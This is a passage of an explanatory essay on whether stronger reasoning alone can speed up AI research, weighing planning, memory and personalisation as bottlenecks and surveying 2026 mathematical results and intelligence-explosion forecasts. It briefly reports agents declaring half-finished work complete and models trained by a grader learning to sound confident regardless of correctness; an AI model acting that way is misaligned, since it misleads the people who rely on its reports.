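# Whether better reasoning alone can speed up AI progress, and how far planning, memory and personalisation limit it

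## The question and the abilities it concerns

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models. AI systems do a growing share of this work. Researchers disagree about what these systems would need in order to do most of it, and about how much faster AI would then improve. Much of the disagreement is about reasoning, the ability to work from given information to a correct conclusion through intermediate steps, as in proving a theorem or finding a bug in a program.

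The reasoning-first view, as one might call it, is that good enough reasoning leads to the other abilities. AI research is a series of hard problems, so a system that reasons well enough can work on them, including its own poor memory or weak planning. Its solutions go into a better system, which does the next round of research faster. People who hold this view can admit that current systems forget things and lose their way in long tasks, but they expect these faults to be fixed soon because AI will do the work.

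On the bottleneck view, planning, acting, memory and adaptation to particular people or workplaces are separate hard problems that better reasoning alone does not solve. Research needs all of them, so the weakest limits its pace. A system that proves theorems but loses track of an experiment on its third day still needs a person to watch the experiment. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe models that solve research-level problems in one go but, on a job of several hours, forget an earlier decision or declare half-finished work complete. They regard this gap as the main obstacle to dependable real-world use. The surveyed papers go back to 2024, so some of the failures come from models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones.

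The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), the research group Epoch AI observed that experts mostly make these forecasts by extending past trends. The trend may be in computing power or in the "time horizon" of models, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Both are indirect measures of what forecasters most want to know, which is how close AI is to doing AI research. Many experts expect full automation of that research to speed up progress enormously, which they call an intelligence explosion. If the reasoning-first view is right, progress could accelerate sharply once reasoning passes some threshold, but under the bottleneck view, scores on reasoning tests could keep rising for years while research sped up much less.

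### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. A model released in March has the same weights in June, however many people have used it and whatever they told it.

Anything else that influences the output must be in the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window may hold the user's instructions, the conversation so far, a few documents and the contents of some files. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect unless something puts it back.

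A model by itself only produces text. To get work done with it, engineers build a harness, software that gives the model tools, notes and a working loop. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, puts the result into the context window and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. The harness may also retry failed steps or share a job among several copies of the model. "Agent" ordinarily means the model and harness together, but Chen and colleagues use it only for the part that chooses the next action, to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and they consider it an open problem to measure how much each contributes to the ability to finish long tasks. A failure on a long task may therefore come from the harness, which an engineer could rewrite in a week.

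### Five abilities and where they part

Reasoning is easiest to recognise when a problem includes all the information needed to solve it. For example, a researcher might give a model the scores from several training runs and ask whether the difference between two methods could be luck. The answer follows from the scores, and someone can check it.

Planning is choosing and revising a sequence of actions that leads to a distant goal. For example, a team with two weeks of computer time and five experiments it would like to run must decide which to run first and what to drop if that one fails. A model could interpret every result correctly and still spend the two weeks on uninformative experiments. A more demanding form is hierarchical planning, which *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post from December 2025, explains as planning actions made up of sub-actions,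 which are made up of smaller ones. Testing a new method, for instance, includes preparing the data, which includes removing duplicates.

Acting means carrying out the steps of a plan in a real environment, such as a set of files or a cluster of computers, and responding to what happens. For example, a good plan may call for a training run to start on Monday, but the run stops that day because the disk is full. The agent has to notice the failure, find out which files it can safely delete and restart the run, even though the plan included none of these steps.

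If the disk fills up again on Thursday and the agent has to work out the remedy from the beginning, it lacks memory, which is keeping information from one step or session so that the system can use it later. Memory is different from a long context window, though people often confuse the two. Chen and colleagues treat context length as a property of the model, the number of steps as a property of the task, and memory as a property of the whole system. Each can vary without the others. A harness that summarises as it goes can let a model with a short window work through a long task, though the summaries may leave out something important. A system whose model has an enormous window still has no memory across sessions if each one starts blank. Information can persist in the window itself, in an outside store such as a file of notes, or in the weights. Continual learning means getting lastingly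 better from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills, for example by becoming better at diagnosing faults on any cluster rather than only keeping a note about the full disk.

Personalisation is adapting to a particular person, team or workplace. Memory lets an agent store a team leader's three requests to see the raw plots before the conclusions, but the agent also needs personalisation to act on those requests by opening the fourth report with the plots.

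The boundaries between these abilities are not sharp. Someone who holds the reasoning-first view will say that planning is just reasoning about actions, and that an agent that reasoned better would have put the plots first. The two sides disagree partly about whether the five abilities are separate research problems or one problem in five settings.

### The stages of AI R&D

To see where each ability comes in, one needs a list of what AI researchers actually do. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States by their tasks. Its entry for computer and information research scientists is too coarse for this purpose: one of the tasks is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which could cover almost anything. Epoch AI therefore drew up a first list for frontier AI companies,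 with over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), the report in which the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", used the same categories to sort the work its researchers give to agents. In outline they are:

- Decide: which projects to start or continue, and where people and computing power should go.
- Design: research ideas, and the engineering specifications that turn them into something buildable.
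- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware under them, and the systems that serve users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, how released systems behave, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category is divided into narrower tasks. "Run", for instance, covers watching runs in progress and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts might plausibly become automatable at very different times, and rated each one from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, under human supervision. The ratings are the group's own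 estimates, which it describes as quite subjective. The list is also modelled on human research, but AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways that no present-day researcher does.

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also thought that an AI system able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI R&D, so they did not regard a lack of ideas as the only thing holding research back.

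### One project from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary project, a company is training a model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, which is a training signal from an automatic check. Here the check compares the model's final answer with the correct one. The model attempts each problem eight times, and training adjusts the weights in favour of the attempts that did better than the average of the eight. A researcher notices that when all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing and the computing power is wasted. The researcher proposes to skip such problems and use the computing power on those the model solves only some of the time.

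The team must first decide whether the idea deserves, say, three weeks of two people's time and a share of the company's chips, when a dozen other ideas are waiting. The team can't calculate the answer, so it needs research judgement, often called research taste, which is the ability to choose which questions, ideas and results deserve effort. It also needs knowledge of the workplace, because a colleague may have tried something similar last year and given it up for a reason nobody wrote down.

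Design turns the idea into a specification, and much of this is reasoning. A problem that is too hard for the model today may be solvable next week, so the team must decide how often the method should retry the problems it skipped. For a fair comparison, the old and new methods should start from the same model and use the same amount of computing power, and the team should repeat each run several times because results vary by chance. The team also has to plan the order of the work, trying a small model first and a large one only if the small one improves.

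Building the change means writing it into the company's existing training code. Getting the logic right takes reasoning, and the rest of the work is acting, which here means editing files, running tests, reading error messages and trying again. The work also requires local knowledge. For example, the code may contain two programs that load the data, and only people on the team know which one still works.

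Then the runs start, and someone has to keep them working properly for days. On the third day a machine fails. The run restarts from its last saved copy of the weights, but that copy didn't include the list of problems to skip, so the run goes back to the old method while still labelled as the new one. The restarted run doesn't crash, so to catch the fault an agent must be watching for it and must remember what the list contained before the failure. The reasoning is easy once the agent has noticed the fault, but acting and remembering over a long period is hard.

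When the runs finish, the new method solves 64% of a set of unseen problems and the old one solves 62%. If repeat runs of the same method also differ by two points, the gain may be luck. Recognising this takes reasoning. Deciding whether to pay for more repeats, or to investigate an odd result outside the original question, again takes judgement.

Last, the team has to explain the result to the group in charge of the company's main training run. That group will ask what happens with a larger model and what the change might break. An account that answers their particular questions needs personalisation as well as correct facts. Their reply leads back to the first stage, where someone decides whether to scale the method up or drop it.

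An agent that wrote the code in an hour instead of a week would shorten this project, but it would not save the run that went wrong on the third day. OpenAI says of its own research that a failure at any step can hold back the whole loop, and that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

### How one list of missing abilities changed

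Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has publicly listed several times what AI systems still lack for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. He was DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

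In a January 2025 interview (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis named "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory" as missing from AI systems. He added that the systems were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, and that they could not invent their own hypotheses. As an example, he asked whether systems that could play Go at the level of a world champion could have invented the game.

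A year later, Hassabis no longer listed reasoning as a separate item. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he said the gaps were continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what is important, and "better long-term reasoning and planning". He also wanted personalisation to go deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. Ideally, he said, the model itself would change over time, but nobody had yet found a technique for that. At an AI summit in New Delhi, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. As an example of inconsistency, he said that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in elementary mathematics when questions were phrased in a certain way.

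Reasoning has only partly dropped off Hassabis's list of unsolved problems. In an April 2026 talk transcribed in Glasp's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he still included "long-term reasoning", along with continual learning and some aspects of memory. He no longer listed the basic ability to reason through a hard problem. The remaining complaints are that systems cannot sustain reasoning over long periods and cannot be relied on for easy questions.

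Hassabis's AGI forecasts changed more than his list of gaps did. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In January 2026 he said five to ten years, and in April about 2030. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress in agents that carry out chains of actions with tools. He had returned to roughly his original dates with most of the original gaps still open. That is consistent only if he expects the gaps to close quickly, although in January 2026 he had leaned towards thinking that one or two big breakthroughs were still necessary.

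These are one well-placed person's answers to interviewers, not measurements. They also require more of a system than AI R&D does. In January 2026 Hassabis wanted AGI to include athletes' physical skill, but a system could correctly choose which mathematics problems to skip, and catch the run that failed on its third day, without any physical skill.

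## What the reasoning breakthrough was and how far it reaches

Reasoning came off Hassabis's list after companies changed how they train models. Until 2024, a language model got most of its ability from pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Such a model tends to answer straight away. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, compared this to asking a person to multiply two five-digit numbers on the spot. Most people need a scratch pad for that, and early models had none. A "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before its answer, serves as that scratch pad. But people mostly publish their conclusions and not the thinking behind them, so human writing contains few chains of thought to copy. McGrew said the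 model therefore had to learn for itself how to think.

### Training with an automatic check

Companies teach this with verifiable rewards. In the invented project, for example, a model attempts each mathematics problem eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program gives an attempt one point if its final answer is correct and none otherwise. For code, the program runs tests instead, and for formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean verifies whether every step follows from earlier ones.

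If two of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, the training program subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each correct attempt then counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these numbers, making the words in correct attempts slightly more likely and those in wrong attempts slightly less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Over many thousands of problems, the model more often does things that lead to correct answers, such as trying a formula on small numbers or noticing a contradiction and starting again.

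Nobody grades the individual steps. An attempt that makes mistakes for a page and then corrects them gets the same point as one with no mistakes, and this is how models learn to correct themselves. But an attempt also gets the point if two errors happen to cancel out, or if no human reader could follow the reasoning.

OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. On that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, up from 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it was made. In the most informative experiment, called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any human-written examples of reasoning.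 The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It also began to write longer chains of thought without being instructed to. These were hard to read and mixed languages, since the reward didn't measure readability. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some readable examples at the start and a reward for keeping to one language.

### Thinking time as a resource

A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer at once, the whole solution must fit into that amount. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. A model that writes these steps down can use each result in the next one. A longer chain of thought also leaves room to check a result or try another approach, so accuracy tends to rise with the time a model spends thinking, even though its weights stay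 the same.

Another way to use computing power is to make many attempts at the same problem. When OpenAI had o1 try each exam problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 74% to 83%. The gain can be much larger when answers can be checked reliably. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^n$. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. More computing power can therefore produce a correct answer, but a company needs a reliable check to identify it. Taking the most common answer doesn't work in this case, because a mistake that the model makes in half its attempts will far outnumber a correct answer that turns up three times in 300.

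McGrew expected 2025 to be the year of reasoning, and he expected progress to slow after that as companies used up the easy improvements. One of these was letting the model use tools during its chain of thought, which o1's preview version could not do but its successor o3 could. There was no sign of a slowdown in 2026, at least in mathematics.

### Three open problems settled in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a scaled square grid, where the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős's grid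 depends on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more unit distances.

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, and it found the proof by itself. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, a figure the original proof did not give. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said he would have accepted the work for the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

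Mathematicians had long known the tools, but not that they were relevant to this problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, part of the model's advantage was that it tried to disprove the conjecture.

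The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. In October OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows roughly like $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. Divided by *n*, this exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* above zero can satisfy the hypothesis.

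Anthropic's AI refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or on the order of ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Both companies put their proofs into Lean. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs of their own, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification.

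The result matters for theory but doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT problems in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A proof checker only verifies that a theorem has been proved correctly, so its usefulness has to be judged separately.

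The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which turn each vector in a space into another vector. An invariant subspace is a smaller space inside the larger one, such as a line through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. The problem excludes the zero subspace and the whole space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most for physics, has a closed invariant subspace. Two mathematicians announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found.

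The answer is no. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history. While working on the proof on 5 November, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the question. The blocks in OpenAI's operator are separated in a way that still allows invariant subspaces. Claude instead linked copies of a block through small perturbations, and had the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

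Lean accepted this proof as well, but no program can confirm that a theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind. Anthropic itself listed small differences between the Lean version and the paper. To address this, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every definition in the Lean statement and found that the statement matched the Hilbert-space question. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

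### How often it works and how much people contribute

AI systems fail at most of the open problems they attempt. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. According to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, the solved problems were under 10% of those OpenAI had given its AI, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. Fortnow also noted that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He still advised readers in December not to expect an answer from AI soon, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

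The human contribution varies widely. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic's researchers contributed nothing until the core algorithm existed. For a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, mathematicians at OpenAI directed a group of 10,000 agents, as Quanta Magazine reported. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean. No one could carefully read a proof that long, so confidence in it depends on Lean's proof checker and on people reading the much shorter statement of the theorem.

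### What "solving reasoning" could mean

People who say AI has solved reasoning may have very different standards in mind. The lowest standard is that models match experts on set problems, which have answers somebody already knows. Contest results show that models have met this standard in mathematics, although Hassabis's complaint about inconsistency still applies.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, models have now also met the higher standard of producing new results on open problems, though they fail on most of the problems they try. All three results described above are counterexamples or algorithms, which a lucky search could arguably find. The Riemann hypothesis is different because it required a proof that something always holds.

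The highest standard is that models reach sound conclusions where no check exists. Much of AI R&D lacks such a check. In the invented project, a test can show whether the code runs, but not whether a small gain deserves more computing power. The mathematical results can't show that models meet this standard, because each ended in a proof that people or programs could check. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it too left people to choose the problems and interpret the results.

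### Whether the skill carries over

Training on checkable problems could still improve reasoning on problems whose answers can't be checked, and McGrew believed that it does. He called intelligence a "thin" problem, meaning that progress in one area spreads to others, and said that work on mathematics also makes a model better at legal reasoning. He did not think this was true of a model's personality, which takes a lot of human effort to design. McGrew had seen OpenAI's research from the inside, but he gave no figures in the interview. Lawyers also often agree on the answer to a legal question, so his example may not show that the gains extend to problems whose answers can't be checked.

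Better evidence comes from the choices a model makes on its way to a proof. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the number of colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. OpenAI's AI has now ruled out five. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) explains that the AI proved that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a better-behaved one, and then that no such well-behaved colouring exists. When the computer scientist Bill Gasarch first heard of the result, he assumed that the AI had searched for a larger network than de Grey's.

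A decision such as giving up on larger networks can earn a reward only through the finished proof, because no program scores the decision itself. If the AI learned to make such decisions from rewards for finished work, training can improve judgement that nobody checks directly, provided that the final result is checked. AI R&D often allows such a check, since researchers can train a model with the new method and measure whether it does better. But that check may take weeks and a large share of a company's chips, and the answer may still be unclear. A company can check millions of contest answers because each takes a fraction of a second, but it could never collect as many rewards from full-scale training runs.

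The quality of the writing is evidence on the other side. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) describes most of OpenAI's October papers as hard to read even for experts. R1-Zero had the same fault, and the likely reason in both cases is that a check on correctness doesn't reward clarity. But when Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of one of the proofs, Claude produced one. Some of what looks like a missing ability may therefore be work that nobody asked the model to do.

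Companies can also train a model on work that has no checkable answer, such as legal arguments or research plans, by having a second model grade it. The training then favours whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong. If the grader gives confident writing higher scores, the model will learn to sound confident.

On this evidence, the skill carries over to unchecked decisions within a problem whose final answer can be checked, and probably to neighbouring subjects. It is much harder to establish whether it extends to questions whose final answers can't be checked, because without a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, it is hard to test a model as well as to train it. Tests of research judgement address this by comparing a model's choices with those of experts, or with how the experiments turned out.

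## The argument that reasoning is enough, premise by premise

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". His machine was already better than people at everything. The reasoning-first view starts from a system that reasons extremely well but still lacks other abilities, so it needs more steps to reach the same conclusion. The argument has four premises:

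1. Skilled thinking is what limits AI progress, so more of it would make progress faster.
2. Most of that thinking is reasoning.
3. A strong reasoner can supply the other abilities it needs, work around their absence or invent them.
4. Each gain makes the next one come sooner.

Someone who rejects only the last premise can still expect AI to give research a large boost that levels off. Rejecting the first premise means expecting a million excellent new researchers to spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

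### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a well-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He argued that AI only has to automate AI research, which people do entirely on computers, rather than everything. He described this work as reading the literature, having ideas, testing them in experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. He thought AI could easily match the best human researchers at this by the end of 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. The argument relies heavily on the number of AI researchers, since he expected a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. He also allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's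 job might be especially hard to automate, which he guessed would cause a delay of a couple of years.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described a series of milestones instead. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding part of AI research as well as a company's best coder, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for a researcher's whole job.

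For each milestone, they estimated a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means one week with AI improves AI software as much as five weeks without it. They also estimated how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI or more computing power for training.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people only | Median forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
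| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise about 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The ranges around these dates are very wide. For superintelligence, the 80% confidence interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

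The AI 2027 team didn't think reasoning alone was enough. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland recalled that when they began writing, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI already seemed very good at everything except long tasks with many steps, and that the main thing left was to train it on those. In this version of the argument, AI lacks one ability, and known methods can supply it.

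Bob McGrew's version of the argument is more about which ideas AI needs than how fast it will progress. He told Sequoia Capital that someone looking back from 2035 would find only three fundamental ideas behind AI: the transformer (the network design used in language models), pretraining at large scale, and reasoning. Everything else would be scaling and refinement, which he expected to be extremely hard. Someone could accept this and still think people will need ten years to do the refining.

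### Whether thinking is what limits progress

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and adding automated researchers doesn't supply any. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important obstacle to his argument. His friend James Bradbury raised the objection by asking why, if extra thinking speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics who already study machine learning don't contribute more to the leading companies' progress.

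Academics may contribute little because they have few chips, which would support the objection, but they may also lack information. McGrew recalled seeing academic papers and recognising things that OpenAI had found long before. People who unknowingly repeat secret work add little, however well they think, and an AI system working inside the company wouldn't have that problem. The academics' record therefore shows that thinking achieves little without chips and up-to-date results, but not how much extra thinking would achieve inside a company that has both.

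Aschenbrenner replied that better thinking saves computing power. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that most projects could manage on between a third and a tenth of the computing power they use, if researchers avoided silly bugs, got things right the first time and ran only informative experiments. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, explains how such savings could multiply: choosing experiments ten times better and learning five times as much from each would give a fiftyfold gain. These numbers are only illustrative, and the critique says that choosing experiments is very hit-and-miss even for people who are unusually good at it.

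### How much of the thinking is reasoning

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation is writing the code, then running and monitoring the experiment. Selection is having ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results imply. They expected AI to master implementation first, because code is plentiful and a program can check it.

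Selection is harder to describe as reasoning from given information, because the information needed to decide often doesn't exist until someone has run the experiment. Aschenbrenner told of an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and whose supervisor, a senior researcher, kept answering that they didn't need to be run because the results were already predictable. Aschenbrenner attributed these predictions to intuition formed over years of trying things out.

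He thought AI systems could easily acquire better intuition than that, because they will have read the whole literature and a company could train them to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. A 2025 experiment gives this some early support. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), it found that AI systems could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The paper also points out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, not the generation and ranking of ideas, so high scores are weak evidence of how well AI systems select ideas.

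Aschenbrenner's reply concedes part of the objection. If AI needs special training to predict experiments, some of the thinking in research is not reasoning, and the argument depends on AI acquiring that other thinking too. The AI 2027 team guessed that much of it would develop on its own. In the team's *Timelines Forecast*, two forecasters estimated that the first superhuman coder would also have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company, although their definition of a superhuman coder didn't require it.

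### Whether a reasoner can make up for what it lacks

A strong reasoner could deal with an ability it seems to lack in three ways. It may already have the ability, as it would if planning is just reasoning about actions. It may work around the gap, for example by storing what it learns in notes because its weights don't change. Or it may do the research that closes the gap, such as finding a method that lets a model learn from its own work.

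Kokotajlo and Lifland put rough odds on what would separate the first superhuman coder from a superhuman researcher. They gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for machines. They gave a 55% chance that the gap would come from a lack of suitable training, so engineers would have to build new practice tasks, such as managing a team of AI coders or predicting a result before the experiment runs. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific problem that no practice task would solve. For instance, a researcher may have to learn from a handful of examples, and the way companies build and train models may not allow that.

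Only the scientific problem is a separate hard problem of the kind the bottleneck view predicts. Even there, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people working without AI would need 2 to 15 years to solve it. They based this on past progress, such as the advance from AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns games from much less play. By their own account, these numbers are largely intuition. In a December 2025 post presenting the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo said he was unimpressed by most claims about what current methods cannot do, because so many had proved wrong over the past decade. He made an exception for two limitations he found especially plausible, in continual learning and in learning from little data.

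These two exceptions point to the main difficulty with the premise, which is that an AI system may need the missing ability to invent it. Research on how to learn from experience takes months and benefits from experience, so a system that can't learn from experience is poorly suited to it.

But the system doesn't have to work alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a period between the coder and researcher milestones when elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents. The scientists supply judgement and memory until the AI has its own. This removes the circularity, but while the AI depends on the scientists, research can go no faster than they can direct it.

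### A researcher who forgets every evening

A model with fixed weights is like a brilliant researcher who wakes up each morning with her education intact but no memory of anything since she started her job. She can leave herself notes before going to sleep. The model's training corresponds to her education, and each new session to another morning.

Notes can replace a good deal of memory. She can record which runs have finished, with their settings and results, and why she gave up an idea, so that she doesn't spend another day on it. She can also leave a plan with the next step marked. With good notes, she may well get more done than a mediocre colleague who remembers everything. Proofs and programs suit her particularly well because a half-finished one is already a written record, so she loses little overnight. That may be partly why AI has done so well in mathematics and coding.

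However, she has to read the notes. If each day adds ten minutes of reading, after 48 working days the notes will take her an eight-hour day to read. Long before that she must start summarising, which means deciding what to keep before she knows what will matter. Suppose a run on Tuesday is slightly slower than usual but gives a good result, so she doesn't mention the speed. On Friday the same slowdown ruins a much larger run. A colleague with an ordinary memory would remember Tuesday's run, but she has no reason to look back at it.

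She also can only write down what she can put into words. McGrew said that when companies try to automate a job, the person who does it can often give examples but can't describe the procedure, because in practice there isn't a single one. The intern's supervisor would probably have had the same trouble explaining how to predict results. The forgetful researcher could keep a list of every past experiment and reason from it each morning, which might work nearly as well as intuition on familiar questions. But it would be slower, and she would start every day as a beginner at anything that takes practice.

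An AI system has advantages that she lacks. It reads much faster, and its harness can save a complete log in place of notes, so Tuesday's slowdown is recorded even though nobody thought it important. The agent still needs a reason to search for it. A company can also copy an AI system. Aschenbrenner argued that a company would have to train only one automated researcher and could then replicate it. Copying passes on whatever the system has already learned. But he also expected the copies to learn from one another and quickly build up the equivalent of thousands of years of experience. For that they would need lasting learning, the ability in question, because sharing notes doesn't pass on what each copy gains from practice.

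Every few months, the company can also train a new model on records of the previous one's work. Each new model could then start with better intuitions about experiments. Until the next round of training, it would have to rely on notes for anything it learned while working.

Forgetting would therefore hurt her most in choosing experiments and noticing the unexpected, and least in work already on paper. If she researched a cure for it, much of the project would consist of code, results and written reasons, which she could pass on to herself. She would be weaker wherever the project depended on a feel for what is likely to work, but her colleagues could help with that. In 2025, McGrew raised a practical form of this problem when he wondered whether agents could write a specification detailed enough for the same agent to make progress the next day with a different context window.

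### Whether abilities have risen together

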